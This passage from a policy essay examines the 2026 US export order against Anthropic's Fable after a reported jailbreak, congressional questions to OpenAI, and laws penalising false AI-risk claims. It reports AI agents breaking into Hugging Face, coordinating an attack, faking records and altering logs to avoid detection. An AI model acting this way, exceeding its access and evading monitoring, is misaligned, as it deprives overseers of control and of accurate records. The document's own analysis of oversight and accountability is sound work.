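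The order's legal basis differed from the event that prompted it. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that he relied on a rule about military intelligence and used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought Mythos's reported hacking ability gave the department's concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person.

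The jailbreak that Amazon had reported prompted the order. At least five other companies called officials on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials had already been alarmed, Nolan writes, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off the firm's access when officials asked.

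| Claim | Who made it | Part it played | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models are exceptionally good at hacking | Anthropic, since April | Made any gap in Fable's safeguards alarming | Anthropic still said so when the order ended |
| A prompt can get past Fable's safeguards | Amazon's researchers | Prompted the order | Anthropic confirmed it, but said weaker models could do the same things |
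| Foreign military intelligence might obtain the models | Lutnick | Legal ground | By 18 June the government had given no official public explanation |
| A China-linked group had already used Mythos | An anonymous source | Reportedly part of the motive | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak | David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump | Public justification the next day | Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious, and later blocked it |

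The fourth claim comes from Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic told him that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

Officials therefore seem to have believed Anthropic's warning about what Mythos could do and rejected its assurance about Fable's safeguards. That was a reasonable way to treat a company's statements, because they had a specific report that contradicted the assurance. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It had also said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely. Amazon's finding was consistent with both statements.

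The important question was whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If those findings are right, withdrawing Fable over this jailbreak prevented almost no harm. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the government's response was out of line with Amazon's report, though Anthropic had shown her the report. An administration official argued that no rival's model had matched Mythos. Both could be right, since a jailbreak that had so far revealed only ordinary abilities might have led to more dangerous ones.

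The two sides disagree even about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the government spent hours that Friday morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and did not explain the threat.

Even a fairly low probability of serious harm could have justified a brief pause to investigate. But the order set no test that Anthropic could pass and no end date. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that on 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done before the order. Officials would have learned more, with less disruption, from an order that named the jailbreak and required an independent retest within a week.

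Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, after Lutnick decided that it had suitable safeguards. The department dropped the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also said that government researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That is better evidence than an ordinary assurance, because those researchers could contradict it, but it is still the company's account of their opinion.

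The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* points out that the department kept the right to bring the licence back if the company broke its commitments. The new filter may have influenced the government's change of mind, so the reversal does not prove that the order was a mistake. Seven weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had broken into real systems, but this does not prove that the order was right, because no jailbreak was involved.

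### Twenty-three questions for OpenAI

Legislators have less power over a developer than the Commerce Department had in June. On 10 August 2026, 29 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. They asked for the logs and for answers to 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). But members of the minority party cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. A week earlier, a Republican subcommittee chairman and his Democratic counterpart had also settled for requesting a briefing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026).

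OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post and a short investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) responded two days later, listing what he thought was still missing.

| Question | What makes it useful, or not | Casar's account of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often have models reached the internet without permission during training or tests? | Logs could contradict a false number | OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but did not count it |
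| Did anyone disconnect monitoring in earlier tests? | It concerns particular events | OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it |
| What risk level did OpenAI assign to these models, when, and who decided? | It asks for a date and a name | No answer |
| What instructions and scoring did the models receive? | The documents exist | The outside reports describe them but do not reproduce them |
| Will OpenAI guarantee that this never happens again? | Nobody could honestly promise it | No answer |

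Casar is a critic of OpenAI and may have judged its reply harshly, but the first four questions are good ones because a false answer would be risky and an evasive one is easy to recognise. Officials can learn almost nothing from OpenAI's silence on the fifth, and a promise would not have helped because the company could have made one without meaning to keep it. The letter's final question, about what OpenAI still did not know about the incident, was also well chosen because it called for a disclaimer specific enough for someone to check later.

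The questions did some good even without any power to compel answers. In summarising the new reports, Casar put on record that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. The tests continued both times. But the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

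Anthropic received a similar letter, and Casar said it had not fully answered most of the questions. He asked OpenAI and Anthropic to respond by 15 September (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

State law might not have required much more disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to Casar's letter, investigators found agents faking records and trying to alter logs to avoid detection, so OpenAI's duty to report would probably depend on whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European Commission is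 better placed than any of these legislators, because it can fine a company for refusing to answer its questions or giving misleading answers. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

### What a false claim costs today

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false assurances. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the ban does not cover many false claims about everyday reliability. The penalties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer could break the ban without facing a fine under the act.

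| Law | What the accuser must show | Usual maximum consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement that was not both honest and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| Federal false-statement law | A knowing and wilful lie on a matter before the federal government | Five years in prison |
| Perjury | A wilful lie under oath | Five years in prison |
| Advertising law | That the advertiser had no reasonable basis for the claim | An order for a first offence, and fines for breaking it |
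| Securities Act, section 11 | A material error or omission in the document used to sell shares | Investors' losses, up to the offering price |

Illinois has a similar ban, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In both states, only the attorney general can enforce the ban. The earlier text of the Illinois bill required the yearly auditor to check compliance with it, which would give someone other than a prosecutor a reason to look for false claims.

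Criminal law doesn't cover every misleading statement to legislators. The federal false-statement law applies to congressional inquiries only if they have a committee's authority, so it probably doesn't cover replies to a letter from 29 members acting on their own. A witness can also mislead without committing perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied truthfully that his company had once had one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account for nearly five years. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the questioner should have pressed him. Legislators who are told that a figure is "less than two" should therefore ask for the exact figure.

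Advertising law comes closest to placing the burden on the speaker. The Federal Trade Commission requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. An advertiser that guesses breaks the rule even if the guess is right. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text. The rule protects consumers, so it would cover a claim on a product page but not a letter lobbying the President, which the Constitution protects as a petition to the government.

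Few of these penalties are large enough to deter a big developer. A fine makes a lie unprofitable only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the lie would earn. If there is a 10% chance that someone will discover and prove a lie, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $100,000. To deter a lie worth $50 million, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and the company's reputation would also suffer.

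Securities law can impose penalties of that size. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and a false statement had inflated the price by 2%, investors could claim about $400 million. Buyers who sue under section 11 don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A statute protects many companies' forecasts from lawsuits if the forecasts carry suitable warnings, but it doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares.

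These rules give Anthropic reason to choose its words carefully in its S-1, the filing for its planned public share sale. In an amendment filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR had already found it plausible that existing models met the threshold. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, investors can challenge even a sincere opinion if it was misleading because the company omitted facts about its basis. A lawyer would therefore compare the filing with Anthropic's private estimates. The filing's wording is consistent with the private estimate METR described, which was an acceleration of just below a factor of two.

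The filing is thus better evidence than an interview, at least on matters that affect the share price. But securities law protects investors, and a company could mislead the public about a danger that investors expect other people to bear. If the truth would not have changed the share price, investors have no loss to recover.

Heavier penalties for false claims can also lead developers to say less about risk. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a company's safest response to the ban on misleading statements is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The exemption for honest and reasonable statements reduces that danger, and large developers still have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But they can keep the summaries short and tell their researchers not to give interviews. A regulator that raises the penalty for false statements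 should therefore also be able to demand answers to specific questions, a power the European Commission has but the 29 House members lacked.
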